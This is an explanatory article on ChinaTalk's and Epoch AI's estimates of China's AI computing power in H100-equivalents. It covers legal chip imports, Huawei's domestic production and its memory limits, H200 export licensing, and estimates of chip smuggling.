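# ChinaTalk's estimate of China's AI computing power: 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents

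## What did ChinaTalk estimate, and what is an H100-equivalent?

AI chips are processors designed to do the calculations needed to train and run AI models. The most sought-after are made by Nvidia, an American company, and since October 2022 the US government has limited which of them can be exported to China. It is hard to know how much computing power China has acquired despite these limits, because smugglers don't report their sales and cloud companies don't disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers.

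In April 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total AI computing power on consecutive days. Aqib Zakaria counted chips, while Nick Corvino added up the work the chips have to do. Each arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power, on paper, of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. They write that they compared numbers only after both had finished.

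ChinaTalk calls itself a "hybrid think tank and media outlet" on China and emerging technology. Jordan Schneider founded and edits it, and Zakaria is one of its analysts. Past funders include Coefficient Giving, the Andrew Marshall Foundation and the AI company Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. The two articles also openly contribute to an American policy debate. Zakaria wants rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, and cites the lack of a reliable number as a reason for them.

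Zakaria's ChinaTalk article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimates the total from the supply side by adding up four pools of chips: those Chinese customers bought legally from foreign companies, those smuggled into China, those Chinese companies made, and those abroad that Chinese users access over the internet. The central values for the four pools add up to 2.84 million H100e, and Zakaria is 90% confident that the total is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

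Corvino's sequel, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates how much AI work China does, from chatbots and business software to surveillance and the training of new models. It then converts that work into the number of chips needed and scales the result up to account for idle chips. This estimate also comes to 2.8 million, but it ranges from 1.9 to 5.6 million depending on how many chips are assumed idle. Corvino attaches no probability to that range and concedes that the two authors may both be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize".

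The headline number varies slightly between articles. Corvino quotes Zakaria's result as about 2.7 million, although Zakaria's own article gives 2.8 million. ChinaTalk's later reply to Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, reports that the two methods converge on "roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million". ChinaTalk's mid-year roundup, *The 20 Most Interesting Ideas We've Found in 2026* (2026), gives 2.7 to 2.8 million. No published calculation supports the 2.5 million figure, which neither original article derives and the later reply does not explain. These differences are small compared with the estimate's interval, which is three million wide.

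Zakaria also compares the total with the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The roundup repeats this fraction. Using the 2.8 million figure, the share is 14 percent, or about a seventh.

Most of the inputs describe conditions around the end of 2025, so the total is best read as the stock at about that date. Such figures go out of date quickly because the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on AI hardware.

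### The unit

China's chips differ enormously in strength, so a plain count of them would mean little. Zakaria borrows a common measure from Epoch AI. The definition in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

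"8-bit" means that the chip represents each number with eight binary digits, either as a floating-point number (FP8) or as an integer (INT8). Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI uses "dense" ratings, which assume that the chip carries out every multiplication instead of skipping zeros. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second.

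The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. Zakaria estimates that Chinese customers legally bought 1,495,352 H20s, which count as 223,658 H100e, or about 8 percent of the 2.8 million total.

Dividing Zakaria's H100e figures by the chip counts also gives the weights of other important chips. Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese product, and the B200 is from Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's.

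| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips needed for 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 6.7 million |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.32 | 3.2 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 3.0 million |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1.3 million |
| Nvidia H100 and H800 | 1.00 | 1.0 million |
| Nvidia B200 | about 2.5 | 0.4 million |

Epoch AI measures computing power against a reference chip because "2.8 million H100s" is easier to picture than a number of operations per second with 21 zeros. It compares chips by their 8-bit speed because developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to run models, and the major laboratories also use them for training. Another format would usually change the comparison little, since halving the number of bits tends to double each chip's peak speed and so leaves the ratio between two chips the same.

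That rule holds only if both chips' speeds are measured in the same number format. ChinaTalk's reply to Huang lists a B200 at roughly 10,000 trillion dense FP8 operations per second, which would make it worth five H100s, twice the weight in the table. The higher figure fits the chip's speed with 4-bit numbers, which the same article gives as about double its 8-bit speed. Comparing a Blackwell chip's 4-bit speed with an H100's 8-bit speed would double the H100-equivalent count for any stock of Blackwell chips.

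These counts are less precise than their digits suggest. Epoch AI, the source of most of Zakaria's sales data, leaves many of its estimates unrounded because this makes their sums slightly more accurate, but it warns against reading them as exact. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The H100-equivalent also compares only chips' rated computing performance, leaving out memory, software and the links between chips. Zakaria acknowledges this and notes that the H20, rated at 0.15 H100e, is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

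### Training, inference and rented chips

The H20 can be both weak and strong because AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training creates a model by adjusting its internal numbers over vast amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Corvino says a cluster of linked chips trains at full capacity for weeks or months, then sits idle or switches to inference. Inference runs around the clock but slows at night. A total in H100e doesn't measure how much of the stock suits each job, and Corvino thinks China may have plenty of chips for inference but still lack enough of the best ones for training.

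A company can also rent chips instead of owning them. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Chinese companies likewise rent chips in data centers outside China, which is called remote access. These contracts were neither secret nor illegal under US law as of May 2026, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). Smuggled chips, by contrast, are physically in China and were brought there in breach of US export rules.

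Zakaria's supply-side estimate of China's compute includes everything that Chinese users can reach, wherever it is located. More than a third of the 2.8 million H100e is abroad. Estimates that cover only chips in China, or only chips that Chinese companies own, should therefore be well below 2.8 million, even if everyone agrees on the facts.

### How wide the ranges are

A 90% interval is the range that the estimator believes has a 90% probability of containing the true value. It is a judgment, because nobody can draw a random sample of smuggled chips and compute a margin of error. Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation for two of the quantities that are hardest to estimate, smuggling in 2025 and remote access. This method gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, picks a value at random from each range, calculates the result, and repeats. The smuggling simulation did this 200,000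 times. The middle result is the central estimate, and the range containing the middle 90% of results is the interval. More draws make the distribution of results smoother but don't improve the input ranges, which come from press reports, court cases and guesswork.

The interval for the total comes from adding up the ranges for Zakaria's four pools. The low ends sum to about 1.75 million H100e and the high ends to about 4.8 million, which matches the published interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million after rounding. Adding the ends this way assumes that the four estimates are all wrong in the same direction together. If their errors are independent, all four are very unlikely to be far too high or far too low at once, so a true 90% interval for the sum would be narrower. The errors may even offset each other, since a Chinese company that cannot get smuggled chips has more reason to rent. If the four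 ranges are right, the published interval is therefore on the cautious side.

The authors are much less sure of the estimate than the interval implies. Zakaria writes that they are confident it is "correct within an order of magnitude" but would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. Taken literally, a factor of ten either way allows anything from 280,000 to 28 million H100e, and the upper end exceeds the estimated stock of the entire world. Zakaria presumably did not mean it so literally. Most likely, the interval covers the uncertainty built into the calculation, and the caveat covers what the calculation may have missed. Zakaria names remote access and smuggling as the two big sources of uncertainty. Corvino considers the demand-side approach the less precise of the two methods and admits to "vibes-based guessing".

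Zakaria's estimate came out in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling dated 29 April 2026, discusses the estimate but dates it to April 2025. The year is evidently a mistake, because the estimate covers smuggling through the end of 2025.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Which chips China could buy, and when, depended on a series of American rules, and the supply-side count follows them closely.

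Until October 2022, Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's best chip, the A100. That month, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips based on how fast a chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and the H800 for China. Zakaria explains that they calculated about as fast as the A100 and the H100, and that only their connections to other chips were slower. An H800 therefore counts as a full H100e.

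In October 2023 the department closed that gap by restricting both chips and setting a much stricter limit on calculating speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had unusually fast memory but about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200. Sales of the H20 began in February 2024, according to Epoch AI's notes on its sales data.

In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a license for the H20 as well, which stopped the trade. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI notes in its smuggling study. Zakaria's count of H20s ends with the April rule.

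In November 2025 the Trump administration decided against exporting a version of Blackwell to China, according to the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). On 8 December it announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for sale to China. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell H200s case by case.

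King (2026) writes in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that licenses reportedly allow each customer at most 75,000 H200s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a full allotment would add about 75,000 H100e, equivalent to about half a million H20s. Zakaria left pending H200 orders out of the total because their regulatory status was still unresolved. When King wrote in May 2026, Blackwell chips still could not be sold to China, but Chinese companies could rent them from cloud providers with no cap per customer.

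## How many AI chips has China bought legally or made itself?

ChinaTalk estimates that by around the end of 2025, Chinese customers had legally bought about 463,000 H100e of foreign AI chips and Chinese companies had made another 904,000 H100e. Together, these make up 48 percent of the 2.84 million total. Zakaria trusts these two figures more than those for smuggled and rented chips, because the foreign sellers are public companies and much of the Chinese data comes from company reports.

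### Legal imports

Nvidia doesn't publish how many chips it sells to China, so Zakaria uses estimates from Epoch AI, which calculates them from Nvidia's revenue and estimated chip prices. The H20 is the easiest to estimate, because Nvidia reported its revenue from the chip and sold nearly all of them in China. Nvidia didn't report separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI infers their numbers from what Chinese customers spent on Nvidia products while those chips were legal. Nvidia sold the A100 worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers took 10 to 20 percent of those sold before the October 2022 controls.

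| Chip | Maker | Units bought | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 197,789 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
| MI250X | AMD | 3,000 | 0.19 | 582 |
| A800 | Nvidia | 121,077 | 0.32 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Nvidia | 116,423 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 1,495,352 | 0.15 | 223,658 |
| MI308X | AMD | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,523 |
| Total | | 1,966,141 | | 462,724 |

Three quarters of these chips are H20s, but they supply less than half of the computing power. Chinese customers bought 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s together provide only about twice as much computing power as the H800s. The A800 and H800, which were legal for just one year, account for a third of the computing power.

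ChinaTalk's weight for AMD's MI308X looks too high. It counts each MI308X as more than four H20s, even though it describes the chip as AMD's equivalent of the H20 and AMD sold it under the same export rules. Giving the MI308X the H20's weight would cut the legal total by about 17,000 H100e, or less than 4 percent.

Epoch AI's median estimate of Nvidia's official sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, while the Nvidia chips in the table add up to about 441,000. Zakaria starts counting in 2020, when the A100 came out, which probably explains most of the difference.

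The 90% interval for legal imports runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Zakaria attributes most of its width to the A100, but the interval also allows for a then-pending MI308X order from Alibaba. The count excludes the H200 orders and pending orders for AMD's MI325X, and it does not subtract chips that have burned out. In the extreme case that every A100 and A800 had failed by now, the legal total would fall by about 101,000 H100e, or 22 percent, and China's overall total by 3.5 percent.

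### Chips made in China

Huawei, best known for telecommunications equipment and phones, supplies 78 percent of ChinaTalk's domestic total with two Ascend models. Epoch AI, in a 2026 study of Huawei's chip production, similarly attributes 80 percent of China's AI computing output to the company. Other makers include T-Head, which belongs to Alibaba, and Kunlunxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu.

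| Maker or chip | Units | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 201,798 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 498,971 |
| T-Head | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,030 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,560 |
| Kunlunxin | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 0.19 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 0.18 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 0.24 | 6,075 |
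| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 0.15 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 0.19 | 2,304 |
| Total | 2,445,000 | | 904,388 |

The Huawei numbers come from Epoch AI's data. In a later study, Epoch AI estimated production of the 910C in late 2024 and 2025 at about 610,000 chips, close to Zakaria's 650,000. For the other makers, Zakaria relies mainly on what the companies have reported, and expects better numbers from the prospectuses several of them will publish when they go public.

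The figures for some of the smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so the count misses about half a year of their output. It also omits companies such as Tsingmicro and Sunrise, which have each shipped at least 10,000 chips but publish no specifications. Neither omission changes the count much, because the five smallest makers in the table supply only 4 percent of the domestic total, and 10,000 chips as powerful as a typical small Chinese maker's would add about 2,000 H100e.

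Zakaria's 90% interval for the domestic total is 560,000 to 1.1 million H100e, and it extends much further below the central figure than above it. The interval is wide mainly because it is uncertain how many H100s a Chinese chip equals, especially a Huawei chip.

### How much is a Huawei chip worth?

The 910C supplies more than half of the domestic total, so its weight of 0.77 H100s matters more than any other conversion in the table. That figure looks odd because Epoch AI found that the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, is worth only about half an H100, and a newer chip would normally be stronger.

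The number format is a possible explanation. The 910C has no built-in support for FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 using 16-bit numbers (FP16). The H100 performs 989 trillion FP16 operations per second.

Epoch AI's study doesn't state the resulting weight for the 910C, but it can be calculated from the study's production estimate for 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips worth 880,000 H100e. About 1.07 million of these are Ascend 950s, which each perform 1,000 trillion FP8 operations per second, making them worth about 541,000 H100e in total. That leaves 339,000 H100e for 430,000 910Cs, or 0.79 each. ChinaTalk, whose definition also allows INT8, gives 0.77. The 16-bit and 8-bit comparisons therefore agree to within about 3 percent, and BF16, the other common 16-bit format, should give a similar ratio.

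The 950 gets a lower weight than the 910C because it contains less silicon. The 910C has two computing dies (individual pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimeters each. Huawei cut each die to about 400 square millimeters in the 950. The new chip has 40 percent less silicon for computing and about a third less computing power.

The number format matters when a developer wants to use FP8. A model that runs in FP8 on an H100 has to run in 16 bits on a 910C, unless the developer converts it to integers. In 16 bits, the 910C performs about half as many operations per second as in 8 bits, which makes it worth about 0.38 of an H100, less than the 950. This may be why Epoch AI calls the 950 Huawei's most powerful chip even though the 910C counts for more in H100e.

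Changing the weight affects ChinaTalk's totals as follows:

| Assumption | H100e per 910C | Chinese-made total | China's overall total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight implied by Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 0.79 | 919,000 | 2.86 million |
| ChinaTalk's weight | 0.77 | 904,000 | 2.84 million |
| Same weight as the Ascend 950 | 0.51 | 734,000 | 2.67 million |
| 910C in 16 bits against an H100 in FP8 | 0.38 | 655,000 | 2.60 million |
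| The same, with the 910B's weight also halved | 0.38 | 554,000 | 2.49 million |

The last row falls almost exactly at the lower end of Zakaria's interval for domestic chips. Even that row's assumption reduces China's overall total by only about 12 percent. The third row is only a sensitivity test, since the 910C is the larger chip and there is no good reason to give it the 950's weight. All these weights rely on Huawei's rated speeds, which outsiders have hardly tested at scale.

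### What limits Huawei's output

These chips are only partly made in China. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found computing dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2024 Huawei got around US export controls by using a company called Sophgo to buy about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies.

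Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, for the 950. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

SMIC's limits probably also explain the smaller dies. Defects are scattered across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimeters. If 70 percent of those dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies would. The same calculation gives about 18 percent for a die the size of the 910C's and 35 percent for one the size of the 950's. A wafer also holds about two thirds more of the 950's dies. On these assumptions, making the weaker 950 instead of the 910C gives Huawei more than three times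 as many working dies from each wafer and about twice as much computing power. SMIC's actual yields may differ, but a larger share of the smaller dies would still work.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers build by stacking memory dies and placing the stack right beside the computing dies. Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates how many chips the stockpile can still support:

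1. It assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks. At 16 gigabytes each, that is about 166 million gigabytes.
2. Huawei then made roughly 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. These contain about 97 million gigabytes.
3. Epoch AI assumes that only 80 percent of chips survive the packaging step, in which the maker joins dies and memory. Huawei therefore used up about 122 million gigabytes.
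4. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 more working 910Cs.

Using smuggled memory in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, for a total of 430,000 that year. Epoch AI calls its estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative. It based the estimate on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, which it converted to gigabytes of memory at an assumed price of $15 each.

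The full estimate for 2026 shows how much depends on each source of memory. The H100e figures follow from the weights above.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
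| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chinese HBM supports only about a seventh of this output. Huawei gets around the shortage with the 950PR, which uses slower memory and reads the user's request, the stage of inference that needs fast memory least. Epoch AI's total of 1.5 million matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. But half of that total, the 750,000 950PRs, also comes from a press report about Huawei's plans, which makes the match weaker evidence.

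If the estimate is right, Huawei will make more computing power in 2026 than ChinaTalk counted for it in all previous years combined, and China's domestic pool will almost double. Huawei will still fall further behind Nvidia in absolute terms. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, in 2026, so Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of the uncertainty ranges.

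The stockpile should run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will need Chinese or smuggled HBM, or chip designs that don't use it. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could use Chinese HBM alone to make about 1 million H100e a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output that year. This is a low estimate because it excludes smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR that need no HBM.

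Some forecasts are more optimistic about Chinese memory and put China's total capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. Epoch AI assumes 2 million, with 30 percent going to HBM, which would be 18 times the HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make roughly 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, several times China's entire stock in ChinaTalk's count but only 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. By 2030, memory would matter less, and the weakness of Huawei's individual chips would hold it back more.

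### H200 sales up to late 2026

China's other way to add computing power quickly is to buy H200s, each of which counts as about one H100-equivalent. The US government has approved far more of them than China has received.

On 19 November 2026 the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published license data for Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If all 879,000 were H200s, they would provide almost twice as much computing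 power as all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

Tencent's 150,000 is double the limit of 75,000 H200s per customer that King reported in May. The committee's figures include AMD chips, which may account for some of the difference. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gives a higher limit of up to 100,000.

No H200s had shipped under the new licenses when Nvidia's financial quarter ended in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By 19 August ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

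By then the obstacle was Beijing, which wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology. The Chinese government admits H200s case by case, and James reports that companies must keep most of the chips the US allows them to buy outside the mainland. Any chips they use there would count toward China's computing power abroad. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

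Nvidia has since stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October, but had no current plans to ship more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reports that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

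The $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because it would mean a price of $4,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that leading Nvidia chips cost $30,000 or more, and at that price $2.4 billion buys at most 80,000. Earlier sales can't explain the gap if exports were still minimal in mid-July. Nvidia books revenue only on delivery to its customers, so it may not yet have recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sold. Alternatively, the 600,000 figure may be too high.

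A figure of up to 80,000 H200s is consistent with several companies receiving 10,000 each. Mainland China has therefore probably received tens of thousands of them, which would add at most about 3 percent to ChinaTalk's total. If the 600,000 in Hong Kong exist and Beijing lets them into the mainland, they would add about 21 percent.

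## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China?

ChinaTalk estimates that smugglers had brought 452,000 H100e of AI chips into China by the end of 2025. That is 16 percent of its 2.84 million total and almost as much computing power as China bought legally. Epoch AI published a more detailed model later in the same month as ChinaTalk's estimate, and it gives 660,000 H100e. Both estimates extrapolate from court cases and press reports, and both have very wide 90% intervals: 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e for ChinaTalk and 290,000 to 1.6 million for Epoch AI.

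Until October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy chips almost as good as Nvidia's best, so ChinaTalk starts counting smuggled chips in 2024. For 2024, Zakaria uses an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval from about 17,500 to 780,000, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. For 2025, Zakaria's own simulation gave a median of 312,000 H100e and an interval of 176,000 to 565,000. The two central figures add up to 452,000, and adding the ends of the two intervals gives the published range.

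Zakaria expected more smuggling in 2025 for two reasons. Nvidia was now shipping large numbers of B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, and the April 2025 rule on the H20 cut off China's main legal supply of chips for inference. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips in a single quarter of that year.

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro, an American maker of AI servers, over a scheme involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers (ChinaTalk gives $2.6 billion). In response, Zakaria raised the simulation's lower bound for smuggling, which increased the median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. Zakaria presents this as a warning that any new piece of evidence can change the estimate a great deal.

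For 2024, ChinaTalk also takes a shortcut by counting CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100e. Its reason is that smugglers have a strong incentive to carry the best chips available, which in 2024 were H100s and H200s. CNAS assumed that about a third were older A100s, worth only 0.32 H100e each, so Epoch AI restates the CNAS estimate as about 103,000 H100e. Using that figure would lower ChinaTalk's smuggling total to 415,000 H100e and its total for China by about 1 percent. But Epoch AI thinks smugglers carried more chips in 2024 than CNAS estimated, and fewer A100s, and its own figure for the year is 159,000 H100e. The shortcut does little harm, because ChinaTalk's 140,000 lies between 103,000 and 159,000.

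### Chips that leave the legal supply chain

Epoch AI estimates the flow of smuggled chips at two points, diversion and resale. Chips are diverted when they leave the legal supply chain, for example when a front company in Southeast Asia orders servers and secretly sends them to China. They are resold when someone in China sells them to a user. Nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

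To estimate how many chips were diverted, Epoch AI collected the cases from 2024 and 2025 that appear in indictments and investigative reporting. It left out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Li Ming | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| "Mike", a broker | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William", a broker | 2,400 | 2,400 |
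| Leslie Zhou | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Three small cases involving A100s | 466 | 147 |
| Epoch AI's total (from unrounded figures) | 157,000 | 282,000 |

The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power. Their share is this high partly because Epoch AI assumes that half of the Supermicro chips and 80 percent of the Megaspeed chips were B200s.

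The 282,000 H100e could be too high, because many of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be too low, because it contains only smuggling that somebody discovered. Epoch AI corrects for both with a Monte Carlo simulation. Using the middle of each range instead of random draws shows roughly how it works:

1. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips. The midpoints reduce the total from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e.
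2. It assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80 percent accurate, which leaves 153,000.
3. It assumes that journalists and authorities have detected about 25 percent of all diversion. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 612,000.

The full simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of the uncertainty about diversion comes from not knowing how much of it goes undetected. Epoch AI gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. In the calculation above, a rate of 10 percent would give 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80 percent would give 190,000. That range covers nearly the entire interval for diverted computing power.

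No data on chip smuggling support the 25 percent detection rate. Epoch AI bases it on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier shipments. The rate could also be higher than 25 percent because big schemes leave more traces than small ones. Two very big schemes dominate the known cases, so investigators may have found a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers. But the rate could be lower because investigations take a long time to become public. The Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to Supermicro's suspicious customer long before prosecutors announced the charges, and other cases may be at that stage now.

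### Chips on sale in China

Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers advertise and reporters can find them. Epoch AI draws on two investigations from 2024. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

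Following CNAS, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. It assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and uses a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when fewer reports gave a number. It assumes each dealer sells 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints for 2024 are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total, not far from CNAS's 140,000. For April to July 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, Epoch AI allows for annual rates of up to about 40,000 chips per dealer, because the Financial Times reported that one seller, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

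Epoch AI also assumes that part of the variation in dealers' sales is common to the whole market and part is specific to each dealer. Treating sales as fully independent would make the total look much too certain, because high and low sales would largely cancel out over 75 dealers, while assuming that all dealers always sold the same amount would make it look much too uncertain.

Some buyers arrange their own imports without dealers, and reporters are unlikely to hear of them. Epoch AI assumes that about 82 percent of smuggled chips go through dealers and scales up the total to include the rest. The resale estimate is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It is even less certain than the diversion estimate, because for a dealer's annual sales alone, the high end of the range is almost 60 times the low end.

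### Why the combined estimate is 660,000

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by repeatedly drawing one random value from each and taking a weighted average. It gives the diversion estimate more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The median of these averages is 660,000 H100e, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

This is higher than a weighted average of the two medians because both distributions have a long upper tail. The medians are 530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for resale, so an average of them that gives more weight to diversion would be below 615,000. To see the effect of the tails, suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9, so each has a median of 2. The nine possible pairs have averages of 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 5, 5, 5.5, 5.5 and 9, and the median of these is 5. It is that high because five of the nine pairs contain a 9, and a single 9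 is enough to bring a pair's average to at least 5.

At least 45,000 of the 660,000 H100e therefore come from Epoch AI's averaging method, not from evidence of additional smuggling. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is fully justified only if the errors on the two sides are independent. They may not be, because Supermicro servers were popular on the Chinese black market and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may be those in the indictment.

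Epoch AI also compares its results with those of CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025:

| | CNAS (2024) or ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled in 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2024 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| Chips smuggled in 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e smuggled in 2025 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The average chip smuggled in 2025 is worth 1.4 H100e in ChinaTalk's estimate and 1.7 in Epoch AI's. If every chip was either a B200 or equal to an H100, those averages imply that about 30 percent were B200s in ChinaTalk's estimate and nearly half in Epoch AI's. Epoch AI has three reasons for the higher share. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the black market, the Supermicro indictment covers B200s diverted from April 2025 onward, and most of the chips missing from Megaspeed seem to be Blackwells.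 The third reason is the weakest because it's unclear whether those chips went to China. The different mix explains a little less than half of the gap between the two estimates for 2025, and Epoch AI's higher chip count explains the rest.

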